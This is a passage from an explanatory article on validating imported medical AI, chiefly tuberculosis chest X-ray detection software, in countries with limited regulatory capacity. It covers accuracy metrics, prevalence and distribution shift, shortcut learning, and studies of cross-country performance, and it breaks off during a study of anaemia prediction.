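# Validating imported medical AI in countries without the capacity to evaluate it

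## What countries import and what they cannot check

Medical AI is software that learns from examples to carry out a clinical task, such as spotting disease on an X-ray, predicting which patients will get worse or suggesting a treatment. A company (the vendor) builds the product from the patient records it can get, tests it on more of them, and asks a regulator for permission to sell it. Health ministries in low- and middle-income countries buy or receive many products that went through this process elsewhere. The country where clinics use the software (the deploying country) may have no staff, data or laboratory to check whether it works as well there as the vendor reports.

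Mateen, Aryeetey and Darko (2025), in *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device*, describe two harms from that gap. In some countries, unclear rules discourage developers from introducing products at all. In others, products spread widely without quality assurance or continuing oversight.

### One purchase

Suppose a ministry wants to find more of the people with tuberculosis in its country. A vendor offers it computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which scores a chest X-ray for signs of the disease. The product has a European certificate, and the vendor advertises 95% accuracy in its brochure. A donor will pay for the first two years.

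The vendor knows the most about the product, including where the training X-rays came from, which version was used in each study, and which results it left out of its marketing, but it also wants to make the sale. The foreign regulator has examined a technical file that the ministry will probably never see, and judged the product for the patients and hospitals under its own jurisdiction. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs prequalification, a product assessment that UN buyers and national regulators use. Mateen and colleagues note that in 2025 WHO published its first specification for an AI product, which covers computer-aided detection (CAD) of tuberculosis. The donor knows what other countries have bought with its money. The ministry knows its budget, its laboratories and roads, and roughly how much tuberculosis the country has. The clinic knows the age of its X-ray machine, how many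 of its patients have had tuberculosis before, and how many never come back for a result.

None of the six knows how accurate the software is on this clinic's patients, because nobody has measured it.

An exported product also loses the supervision required at home. *One tool, many rulebooks* (2026), from the radiology trade site AuntMinnieEurope, compares one chest-CT tool in Vienna and in Dubai. European law calls for a conformity assessment, a competent person with authority to overrule the tool, and stored logs. Some of this is still to come, since under a provisional deal from May 2026 the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI inside medical devices start in August 2028. Dubai has health-data rules and policy requirements, but no AI statute with equivalent duties. A European certificate therefore does not guarantee a ministry elsewhere that the tool will be supervised as European law requires.

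### From an image to a decision

The developer of a CAD product collects many thousands of chest X-rays, each with a label: tuberculosis or not. Training adjusts the numbers in a neural network until its outputs for those images are close to the labels. In the clinic, the software takes a new digital X-ray, converts it to the format the network requires, and returns a single score, often between 0 and 100. The score is not generally the patient's chance of having tuberculosis, and a 60 from one product may not mean the same as a 60 from another.

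Before a nurse can act on a score, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software counts a patient as positive. Patients above the threshold go on to a sputum test, which other patients usually don't get. The choice depends on how many sputum tests the programme can afford and how many missed patients it can accept. The vendor may suggest a threshold, but it doesn't know either of these things.

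To measure accuracy, the evaluator needs to know who was really sick. The reference standard is the test or judgement that the evaluator takes as the truth. For tuberculosis the usual choice is sputum culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from what the patient coughs up. Here is an invented clinic with 1,000 patients, all of whom had both an X-ray and a culture:

| | Tuberculosis by culture | No tuberculosis by culture | All |
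|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 45 | 285 | 330 |
| Score below the threshold | 5 | 665 | 670 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 665 of 950, or 70%. Of the 330 people flagged, 285 do not have the disease, and that share depends heavily on how common the disease is.

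If "accuracy" in the brochure means the share of all patients whom the software classifies correctly, this product scores 71% (45 plus 665, out of 1,000). A program that flagged nobody would score 95%, because it would be right about the 950 healthy people, but it would miss every case. A useless product could therefore achieve the figure in the brochure, so the ministry should ask instead for sensitivity and specificity, together with the threshold that produced them.

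The threshold matters because sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. If the clinic raises the threshold and changes nothing else in the software, it might now flag 40 of the sick patients and 190 of the healthy ones. Sensitivity then falls to 80% and specificity rises to 80%. The clinic does 100 fewer sputum tests but misses five more people with tuberculosis.

Vendors often quote the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random sick person scores higher than a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. The clinic has 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.88 means that the sick person has the higher score in 41,800 of them. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5. AUC is useful for comparing products on the same patients, but it doesn't show how many sick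 people the clinic will miss at the threshold it uses.

How informative these numbers are also depends on the reference standard and on where the patients came from. If the vendor used a radiologist's opinion in place of culture, "90% sensitivity" means that the software flagged 90% of the patients the radiologist called sick, including the ones the radiologist got wrong. External validation means measuring a finished model's accuracy on patients from a place or time that the developer did not use to build it. Without it, a high score may partly reflect quirks of the hospitals that supplied the training images.

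### What it takes to check

To fill in that table for its own patients, and to act on the result, a country needs:

- regulatory staff who can read a validation study and notice, for example, that the reference standard was weak;
- labelled local data, here X-rays from the country's own clinics, each with a culture result for the same patient;
- a reference laboratory that can produce those culture results reliably;
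- computing to run the software on the stored images, preferably without sending them to the vendor;
- legal powers to demand documents, refuse a product or take it off the market;
- money for all of this, including after the donor leaves.

These depend on one another. Good engineers cannot test a product without labelled images, and a careful study changes little if the regulator has no legal power to refuse the product.

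The best figures on how scarce this capacity is come from Africa. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Critical call* (2024) reports two surveys, from 2020 and 2023, with responses from 40 national regulators. Thirty-four countries had an authority responsible for medical devices, a category that includes medical software, but 21 had no published national law establishing a framework to regulate them. Only three regulators said they applied all of WHO's recommended pre-market requirements. Eleven had a full system for monitoring products on the market, and twelve had none. Six countries had analysed their own gaps and commonly found missing or vague laws, no laboratory for checking device quality, too few staff with too little expertise, and poor coordination between agencies. All of this is self-reported, so the true position could be worse. The surveys also covered devices in general,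 and a regulator that can inspect syringes and infusion pumps may have nobody who can evaluate a neural network.

Some of this has improved since. According to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025), the share of member states with an authority mandated to regulate devices rose from 51% in 2021 to 85% in 2025. But only 25 of the region's 47 countries regularly carry out market surveillance of all medical products, and the report lists inadequate funding and limited capacity to regulate innovative products among the unsolved problems.

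The shortage extends beyond Africa. In *AI Governance in Health*, Leal, Kohan and Yap (2025) studied eight countries, including Brazil, India, Vietnam and Zambia as well as the United States and the United Kingdom. They found persistent gaps between national AI strategies and the ability to enforce them, particularly in monitoring products after sale.

### How WHO grades regulators

WHO rates national regulators at four maturity levels. At level one, some elements of a regulatory system exist. At level two, the system is evolving and performs some of its essential functions. At level three, it is stable, well-functioning and integrated, and at level four, it is advanced and keeps improving. The 2025 progress report from the WHO Regional Office for Africa puts 37 of the region's 47 regulators at level one, one at level two and seven at level three, with no data for two.

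Those ratings do not cover medical devices, for which WHO published a separate version of its assessment tool only in December 2024. The device version covers seven functions: the regulatory system as a whole, market authorization, surveillance after sale, licensing of establishments, inspections, laboratory testing and oversight of clinical trials. Sillo (2025), in *WHO Regulatory Updates*, breaks it down into 250 sub-indicators, including 33 for level one, 42 for level two and 121 for level three, so the step up to level three is by far the largest. In March, WHO (2026) announced that Singapore was the first country to reach level four for devices.

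Mateen and colleagues claimed in December 2025 that Ghana's regulator is the only one in Sub-Saharan Africa that systematically reviews AI devices, and that no national authority in the region has reached level three for medical devices.

The claim about device ratings probably still holds. Nigeria is the nearest candidate. WHO formally assessed its device regulation in November 2024, and Kijo (2025), in *Updates from WHO*, lists follow-up sessions on its improvement plan in August and October 2025. In March 2026 an official of the Nigerian agency, NAFDAC, still gave level three as the goal of that exercise, with no result reported (Ade-Abolade, 2026, *Participation in IMDRF*). Senegal had got as far as an assisted self-assessment in September 2025, according to Prat (2026), in *World Health Organization Update*. Two African announcements of level three in August 2026 concern other products.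 WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026) covers medicines and imported vaccines, and SAHPRA's *South Africa Maintains WHO Maturity Level 3 (ML3) for Vaccine Regulation* (2026) covers vaccines. A ministry can check a particular country's current position in WHO's *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* (2026), updated on 24 August.

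The claim about Ghana is shakier. The paper gives no separate source for it, and Ghana's own regulator is among the authors' affiliations (which means they would know about Ghana, and may know less about everyone else). Other regulators have been moving:

- Kenya has a new guideline on registering medical device software, according to slides from IMDRF (2025), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. Its Pharmacy and Poisons Board is also drafting rules for AI in healthcare, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare*.
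- South Africa's regulator set out what it expects of AI devices in SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The same document concedes that the agency has not begun registering individual medical devices of any kind. It licenses the companies that import them, and those companies list their products.
- Nigeria's hospitals, clinics and telemedicine platforms already use AI devices, but Ahanwa (2026), in *NAFDAC Regulation of AI-Powered Medical Devices in Nigeria*, finds no framework designed for them.

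Drafting rules is different from reviewing products, and none of these documents shows a second regulator doing systematic reviews. Ghana may well still be the only country with a regulator that does them, but that claim should be made with caution by the end of 2026.

Even reaching level three would not show that a country can assess AI. Mateen and colleagues want WHO to add an annex to the device tool listing what a regulator needs before it relies on a WHO assessment of an AI product, including the means to monitor that product in use.

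### Three questions for the ministry

The ministry with the brochure has to find out three things, and they call for different evidence.

An importing country needs to know whether the product it receives is the one that was tested. Vendors update their software, and a certificate covers a particular product for a particular use, such as reading digital X-rays of adults. The versions in the published study, on the certificate and on the clinic's computer may all differ. The threshold needs checking too, since moving it changes sensitivity and specificity as much as a new version might. These checks mostly take paperwork and persistence, so a ministry with one careful official can do much of the work.

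Checking whether a device is accurate locally requires local patients, a reference standard and someone to compare the device's results against that standard, so the lack of capacity matters most here. SAHPRA, the South African regulator, asks applicants whose device was trained on data from outside the country, "does it perform equally well on local populations?" It also requires higher-risk AI devices to have prior approval from one of six foreign jurisdictions or WHO prequalification, and reserves the right to ask for more information. SAHPRA evidently does not regard foreign approval as sufficient evidence that a device works equally well on local patients.

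The ministry also needs to know whether the software improves care in its own clinics. Suppose it performs in the clinic exactly as in the table. It flags 330 people, and if the laboratory can process only 200 sputum tests, 130 of them wait or go home. The 45 with tuberculosis benefit only if they get a confirmed result and start treatment. If the clinic's nurses were already sending 40 of those 45 for testing because of their cough, the software has added only five patients, and the clinic has paid for a licence and many extra tests. The ministry therefore has to compare care with and without the software, and count patients who start treatment as well as correct scores. WHO's 2025 specification for tuberculosis CAD does not cover clinical benefit, which prequalification normally leaves out. Mateen and colleagues think this is a poor fit for CAD in particular, because researchers still dispute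 whether it is worth its cost. They read much of the evidence as showing that it is not.

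## Why accuracy changes when the population changes

A CAD product that flagged 90% of the people with tuberculosis in its vendor's study may flag a smaller share in another country, even if the software is unchanged. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the patients, X-ray machines and reference standard in the study that measured them, as well as on the product. Researchers call a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on distribution shift.

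### The joint distribution and its parts

X is the software's input, here a chest X-ray, and Y is 1 if the patient has tuberculosis and 0 if not. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of X-ray and disease status occurs in a population. The developer trains the software on a sample of X-rays from one population to estimate P(Y given X), the probability that a patient with a particular X-ray has tuberculosis.

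The joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

P(X) is how common each kind of X-ray is, and P(Y) is the prevalence of the disease. P(X given Y) describes what X-rays look like in people with the disease and in people without it. Sensitivity is measured only in people with the disease (Y = 1) and specificity only in people without it (Y = 0), so both depend on P(X given Y) but not directly on prevalence. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, also depends on prevalence.

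Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sorted the ways in which two medical datasets can differ. They added a variable Z for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image records imperfectly. Here are their types, slightly adapted to tuberculosis software:

| What differs abroad | Part that changes | Example | What it disturbs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | P(Z), and through it P(X) | More older patients, with more old lung damage | Specificity and AUC |
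| Prevalence | P(Y) | Tuberculosis is five times rarer | Positive predictive value |
| Relation between findings and disease | P(Z given Y), and through it P(Y given X) | More patients have HIV, which may change how tuberculosis shows in the lungs | Sensitivity and AUC |
| Equipment or image quality | P(X given Z) | A portable machine produces paler images | Sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold |
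| Definition of the label | P(Y given X), with Y as recorded | One laboratory counts very faint positive results and another doesn't | Potentially every measure |

If tuberculosis becomes rarer and nothing else changes, any given shadow on the lung is less likely to be tuberculosis. In practice, several things usually change together. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes a test of a skin-condition model from US clinics on patients in Australia and New Zealand, where the equipment, demographics, disease prevalence and season all differed.

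### Prevalence

Suppose that a product has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity everywhere. These were WHO's targets for a tuberculosis triage test, according to Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*. (WHO (2025) has since updated its targets for screening tests.) Out of 1,000 patients:

| | 10% have tuberculosis | 2% have tuberculosis |
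|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 20 |
| Sick patients flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Healthy patients | 900 | 980 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 270 | 294 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 360, or 25% | 18 of 312, or about 6% |

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At 10% prevalence, the laboratory does four sputum tests for every case it finds, and at 2% it does about 17. The software misses ten cases in the first population and two in the second. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* points out that prevalence determines the absolute numbers of missed cases and of people treated unnecessarily, whatever the sensitivity and specificity.

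Real programmes can differ more than this. In *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) studied 1,890 people, of whom 91.5% had at least one symptom and 15.3% had tuberculosis. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people in Uganda, including passersby at markets and transit hubs, and found tuberculosis in 382, or 0.7%. They did no sputum tests on people with the lowest scores, so the true figure is probably a little higher. A product with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 35% in the Lusaka group and 2% in the Ugandan one.

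Some medical models output a probability of disease, and the correct probability depends on prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with a given image has the disease change in proportion to the odds of disease in the population. Moving from 10% to 2% prevalence multiplies the odds by (2/98) ÷ (10/90), or about 0.18, so an output of 50% that was correct in the first country should be about 16% in the second. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that a change in prevalence could make the probabilities wrong, the old decision rule a poor one, and performance figures from the development data misleading. It proposes using an estimate of local prevalence, which a ministry may well have, to correct the outputs and reset the decision rule.

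AUC doesn't change with prevalence, because it compares a sick person with a healthy one, however many of each there are. The average of sensitivity and specificity is also safe to compare across datasets with different prevalence, according to *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023).

### Severity and other lung conditions

The calculation held sensitivity and specificity fixed, but they often change too. Sensitivity is an average over sick people, some of whom are easier to detect than others. Suppose a product flags 95% of patients with advanced tuberculosis and 70% of those with early disease. A hospital sees 40 advanced cases and 10 early ones, so the product flags 38 + 7 = 45 of the 50, a sensitivity of 90%. A community screening programme, which finds people at an earlier stage, sees 20 advanced cases and 30 early ones. There the product flags 19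 + 21 = 40 of the 50, a sensitivity of 80%.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* reports an extreme example of this in people who lived with a tuberculosis patient. Three CAD products had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.91 for tuberculosis that was already present, but only 0.60 to 0.65 on the first X-rays of people who developed the disease later. Many of those people may have had nothing visible at the time.

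Specificity is an average over people without the disease, so it depends on their other lung conditions. Qin and colleagues tested 12 products on X-rays from a South African survey. At a threshold of 0.5, the product qXR had a specificity of 87.3% in people who had never had tuberculosis, but 37.3% in people who had had it before, since the disease can leave scars. At those rates, overall specificity would be about 85% in a clinic where 5% of the people without current tuberculosis had had it before, and about 67% where 40% had.

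Measured accuracy depends just as much on which people a study counts. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues estimated a specificity of 83.6% for qXR at a threshold that gave roughly 90% sensitivity. Three earlier studies of the same product had reported specificities from under 50% to 62% at similar sensitivity. Those studies counted only people with a valid sputum result, which in practice meant people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. The Ugandan estimate also includes the many people with clear lungs, whom the software easily classifies correctly. Its sensitivity estimate is less certain, because 83% of the people screened scored too low to get a sputum test. The researchers assumed that 0.1% of this group had tuberculosis; if 0.3% did, sensitivity would be 74.5%.

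The same pattern appears across many kinds of medical tests. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in 35% of the meta-analyses they examined. Specificity tended to be lower where disease was more common, but there was no systematic effect on sensitivity. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) later examined a large sample of studies and found both lower specificity and higher sensitivity at higher prevalence. Prevalence probably doesn't cause this by itself. Leeflang and colleagues attribute it to mechanisms such as differences in the mix of patients, since clinics where a disease is common tend to see sicker people, including those who turn out to have something else.

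AUC can also fall simply because patients are more alike, which makes them harder to rank. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 cardiovascular models. Their median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the patients being more alike.

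### Changed meanings, machines and labels

The same score can also indicate a different chance of tuberculosis in different patients. Among people in Uganda who scored at least 0.9 and had a valid sputum test, 37.3% of those under 40 had tuberculosis, compared with 16.4% of those aged 40 and over. Sung and colleagues think that older people more often have other lung conditions, including unrecognised past tuberculosis. A high score would therefore be less likely to indicate tuberculosis in a country with an older population.

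HIV is the standard example of a factor that changes how the disease looks, but the evidence that it makes CAD less accurate is mixed. Earlier evaluations found one product, CAD4TB, significantly less accurate in people with HIV. In the South African study, AUCs were generally lower in this group, but no difference was statistically significant. Castro and colleagues consider this kind of shift especially difficult because correcting for it requires strong assumptions about how the disease looks in the new place.

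Images of the same patient can differ with the equipment used. *RadEdit* (2023) notes that scanners and imaging protocols affect resolution, contrast, the patient's position and the markings on the image. Suppose that a new machine lowers every score by ten points. The ranking of patients stays the same, so AUC does too, but a sick patient who would have scored 65 now scores 55 and falls below a threshold of 60. A local study that reported only AUC would not reveal this problem. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model may perform worse even when measurements are taken more carefully than in its development data.

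*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanner differences among the causes of "covariate shift", in which the mix of images, P(X), changes but the probability of a diagnosis given an image, P(Y given X), stays the same. That assumption is convenient but may not hold. If a new scanner makes every image paler, a given shade of grey now comes from a lung that would have looked darker on the old scanner, so P(Y given X) can change too.

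Finally, two countries may use different definitions of who is sick. Xpert, a rapid molecular test of sputum, sometimes returns a "trace" result, the faintest positive it can give. Sung and colleagues counted trace results as tuberculosis in their main analysis, where they made up 81 of the 382 cases. Qin and colleagues counted them only if a culture was also positive. A patient with a trace result but no positive culture could therefore count as a case in the Ugandan study but not in the South African one. The effect on measured accuracy can be small, as when leaving out the trace results moved one Ugandan estimate of sensitivity from 76.9% to 79.1%.

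Labels that come from a person's opinion are less stable. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and agreed unanimously on only 52. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image first would have changed the label. It would change a radiologist's reading but not the result of a sputum culture. A model trained on radiologists' readings learns to copy those radiologists, so a country whose radiologists follow other conventions will find it less accurate even if the patients are identical.

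### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A model can also score well by using signs that have nothing to do with the lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. Mount Sinai labelled 34.2% of its images as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

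A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. When tested on each training hospital separately, it had an AUC of 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Some clues were obvious, such as the metal tokens technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most individual regions of an image.

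The researchers tested this explanation by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept pneumonia at 5% overall and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut therefore raised the score a developer would normally report while making the model worse elsewhere.

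The study's Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures for Indiana are imprecise, and accuracy was significantly worse outside the training hospital in only three of five comparisons. The network is also old, and it worked on images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, which the researchers thought might encourage shortcuts. But the incentive to learn shortcuts comes from the training data, and a developer creates the same incentive by taking tuberculosis images from a chest hospital and normal images from a screening van.

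Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar problem in later work on a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the patients on hospital details such as the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

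Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that has learned to spot the tubes could do well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

### What X-rays without diagnoses can tell

A ministry may have thousands of stored X-rays but no sputum results to go with them. Without those results, running the software on the X-rays doesn't show how accurate it is.

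Suppose a vendor tested its software on X-rays from 1,000 people, 10% of whom had tuberculosis. The software flagged 360 people, including 90 of the 100 with the disease. A clinic abroad then runs the same software on 1,000 of its own X-rays, and it flags 480. There are at least two possible explanations for the increase.

- There is more tuberculosis, and the X-rays of sick and healthy people look the same as in the vendor's study. With prevalence p, the flagged share is 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.48, so p is 30%. The software misses 30 sick people and wrongly flags 210 healthy ones, an error rate of 24%.
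- There are more damaged lungs of every kind, and a flagged patient is as likely as before to have tuberculosis. Then 120 of the 480 flagged people have it, and so do about 8 of the others. The software wrongly flags 360 people, and the error rate is about 37%.

Two countries could thus have the same X-rays and the same scores but different numbers of tuberculosis patients, 300 in one and 128 in the other, and evaluators could detect the difference only by using a reference standard.

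*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even with perfect knowledge of P(X,Y) at home and P(X) abroad, it is impossible to work out an arbitrary model's accuracy abroad without assumptions strong enough to fix P(Y given X) there. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) shows for a simple case that when two places differ only in their labels, no amount of unlabelled data can determine which labelling rule is right.

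Vendors may still offer estimates of this kind, and some of the methods are good. Garg and colleagues' method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of home cases above it equals the model's accuracy at home. The share of new cases above that threshold is then the estimate of the model's accuracy on them. On standard image and language datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues say the method must fail for some kinds of shift, and a ministry can't tell from the images alone whether it faces one of these.

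Unlabelled images are still useful. They show whether the software can process the local files and how many people it will flag, so the clinic in the example knows that it needs 480 sputum tests. They can also reveal that something has changed, and sometimes what changed.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, used chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina to test two ways of detecting a change: tracking the model's scores and comparing the images themselves. Tracking scores worked best for changes in prevalence but was much worse for changes in equipment. With 250 mammogram exams, it caught only 25% of scanner changes, while most methods that compared images caught at least 80%. On chest X-rays, tracking scores caught fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. A ministry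 that tracks only the scores could therefore miss a new machine. Comparing images takes more resources, including a reference set of one or two thousand images and someone to run the analysis.

Unlabelled data can also give an estimate of prevalence if we assume that a given condition produces the same symptoms in both populations. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) applies this assumption to causes of death, where the symptoms of a given cause are probably similar in hospitals and at home even though the mix of causes differs. Its method combines a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. The arithmetic is the same as in the first explanation for the 480 flagged patients, and the estimate will be wrong if the symptoms differ.

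### Valid for whom

If accuracy depends on the patients and the setting, calling a product "validated" is incomplete unless both are specified. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue that a model can only be valid for a particular population and setting. Targeted validation means first deciding where and for what a model will be used, then testing it on data that match that use. Their example is a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built and tested it in Manchester, so there is good evidence for using it there. A hospital in London needs a new test of the same model. A study in Australia and New Zealand offers little evidence for either city, but would be very valuable to a hospital in Sydney.

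A model's accuracy in a new place can differ widely from its average across many places. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the expected range in a new place was 0.63 to 0.87.

An average within one place can also mislead. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) sorted Dutch heart-valve patients by how closely each resembled the patients used to develop a model. In some tests the overall result was poor although the model worked as expected for certain groups, and in others the overall result looked acceptable although the model had serious weaknesses in particular groups. They measured resemblance with a network trained once on the development data, which a vendor could in principle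 provide without sharing any patient records. They used it on tables of patient characteristics, so it would still need testing on X-rays.

Often no study has tested the tool on patients like the buyer's. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between a study's patients and the buyer's intended patients a "validation gap". They recommend describing it openly and, where the data allow, reweighting the published results to match the local mix of patients. The calculation with past tuberculosis is a simple example of reweighting. A ministry that knows what share of its patients have had the disease can adjust a published specificity in a few minutes. It has to assume that the specificity within each group is the same locally, which may not be true if the X-ray machine is different.

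Sperrin and colleagues think a clinic may not need a full new study if earlier studies covered sufficiently similar patients and settings, and accuracy varied little between them. But Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before a model goes into use, and say that even good results from tens of places can't guarantee good results in the next. For a ministry with few sputum cultures to spare, a reasonable compromise is to rely on a neighbour's study when the software version, machines and patients are similar, and to use its own cultures on the groups that the study left out.

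## Medical models tested in other countries

Researchers have seldom measured how accurate a finished medical model is in another country, especially a poorer one. Outside tuberculosis, they have probably done so most often for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. Even so, *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review covering low- and middle-income countries, included only six studies. Across all diseases, the results range from almost no loss of accuracy to almost complete failure.

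### Stored slides, images and survey records

The clearest success is in prostate cancer. Pathologists check thin slices of biopsy tissue for cancer and grade how aggressive it looks. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) tested three models trained for this task on 51,247 scanned slides from Sweden and Norway. The test used 339 slides from all 185 eligible patients at a private hospital in Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, between 2013 and 2024. One Iraqi pathologist's readings served as the main reference standard. A second Iraqi pathologist read 337 of the slides, and a Norwegian specialist read 59.

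The models did about as well in Iraq as they had at ten European sites. In Iraq, they flagged 97% to 99% of the slides with cancer, compared with 90% to 100% across the European sites. Specificity in Iraq was 94.5% for the model built specifically for the prostate, and 85% and 88% for two adapted from general-purpose pathology models, compared with 87% to 97% in Europe.

The researchers measured agreement on the grades with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Their version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On the 59 slides that all three pathologists read, the average kappa was 0.801 between a model and a pathologist, and 0.799 between two pathologists. With so few slides, the 95% confidence interval for agreement between pathologists ran from 0.644 to 0.910, so the comparison could have missed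 a real difference.

Each slide also went through three scanners, including a low-cost compact one, and most slides got the same grade on all three. Muhammad Ali and colleagues suggest that a laboratory with no digital equipment could use a compact scanner to test a model on its own slides before buying a larger one. But the conditions were favourable. Some old slides had faded, so the team cut fresh ones from the stored tissue and shipped them to Sweden, where staff did all the scanning and manually repeated any scan that was out of focus. A laboratory in Erbil that did its own scanning on a busy day might get worse images. Two of the researchers hold shares in Clinsight AB.

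The worst results come from endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the gut. In *SAGE*, Oli, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected 1,300 images from 290 patients at Dhulikhel Hospital in Nepal. They trained two standard neural networks on European images to name what an image shows, such as a polyp, an instrument or a particular part of the gut, then tested them on the Nepalese images.

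They scored the networks with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = (2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value) / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if sensitivity and positive predictive value are both high. In the invented tuberculosis clinic with 1,000 patients, sensitivity was 90% but positive predictive value was only about 14%, which gives an F1 of 0.24. Like positive predictive value, F1 depends on how common each finding is.

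| Training images | Network | F1 on European images | F1 on Nepalese images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperKvasir (Norway) | ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| HyperKvasir (Norway) | DenseNet-121 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| GastroVision (Norway and Sweden) | ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| GastroVision (Norway and Sweden) | DenseNet-121 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

These falls are very large, but the European and Nepalese datasets differ in more than the patients' country. They use different categories, so the researchers had to convert one set into the other with help from specialists. The European networks choose one category per image, while a Nepalese image can have several. The Nepalese labels are also uncertain. When three experts labelled the same 100 images, their agreement on the section of the gut shown was only 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

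There is also some evidence that the European training helped in Nepal. Networks trained on Norwegian images and then on Nepalese ones did better than networks trained without the Norwegian images. They had evidently learned something about guts that applied in both countries, although the F1 of 0.12 did not suggest this. I would therefore read the table as evidence that a European model can fail badly when used without adaptation, but as poor evidence of how much of the failure is due to the patients.

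A blood test shows which children have anaemia, which avoids the problem of labels. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) used household surveys of 68,856 children under five in 16 countries, all conducted under the same protocol. The researchers trained four kinds of model to predict anaemia from facts such as the child's age and growth, recent illness, the mother's schooling, household wealth and altitude. They trained each model on data from 15 countries and tested it on the one left out.

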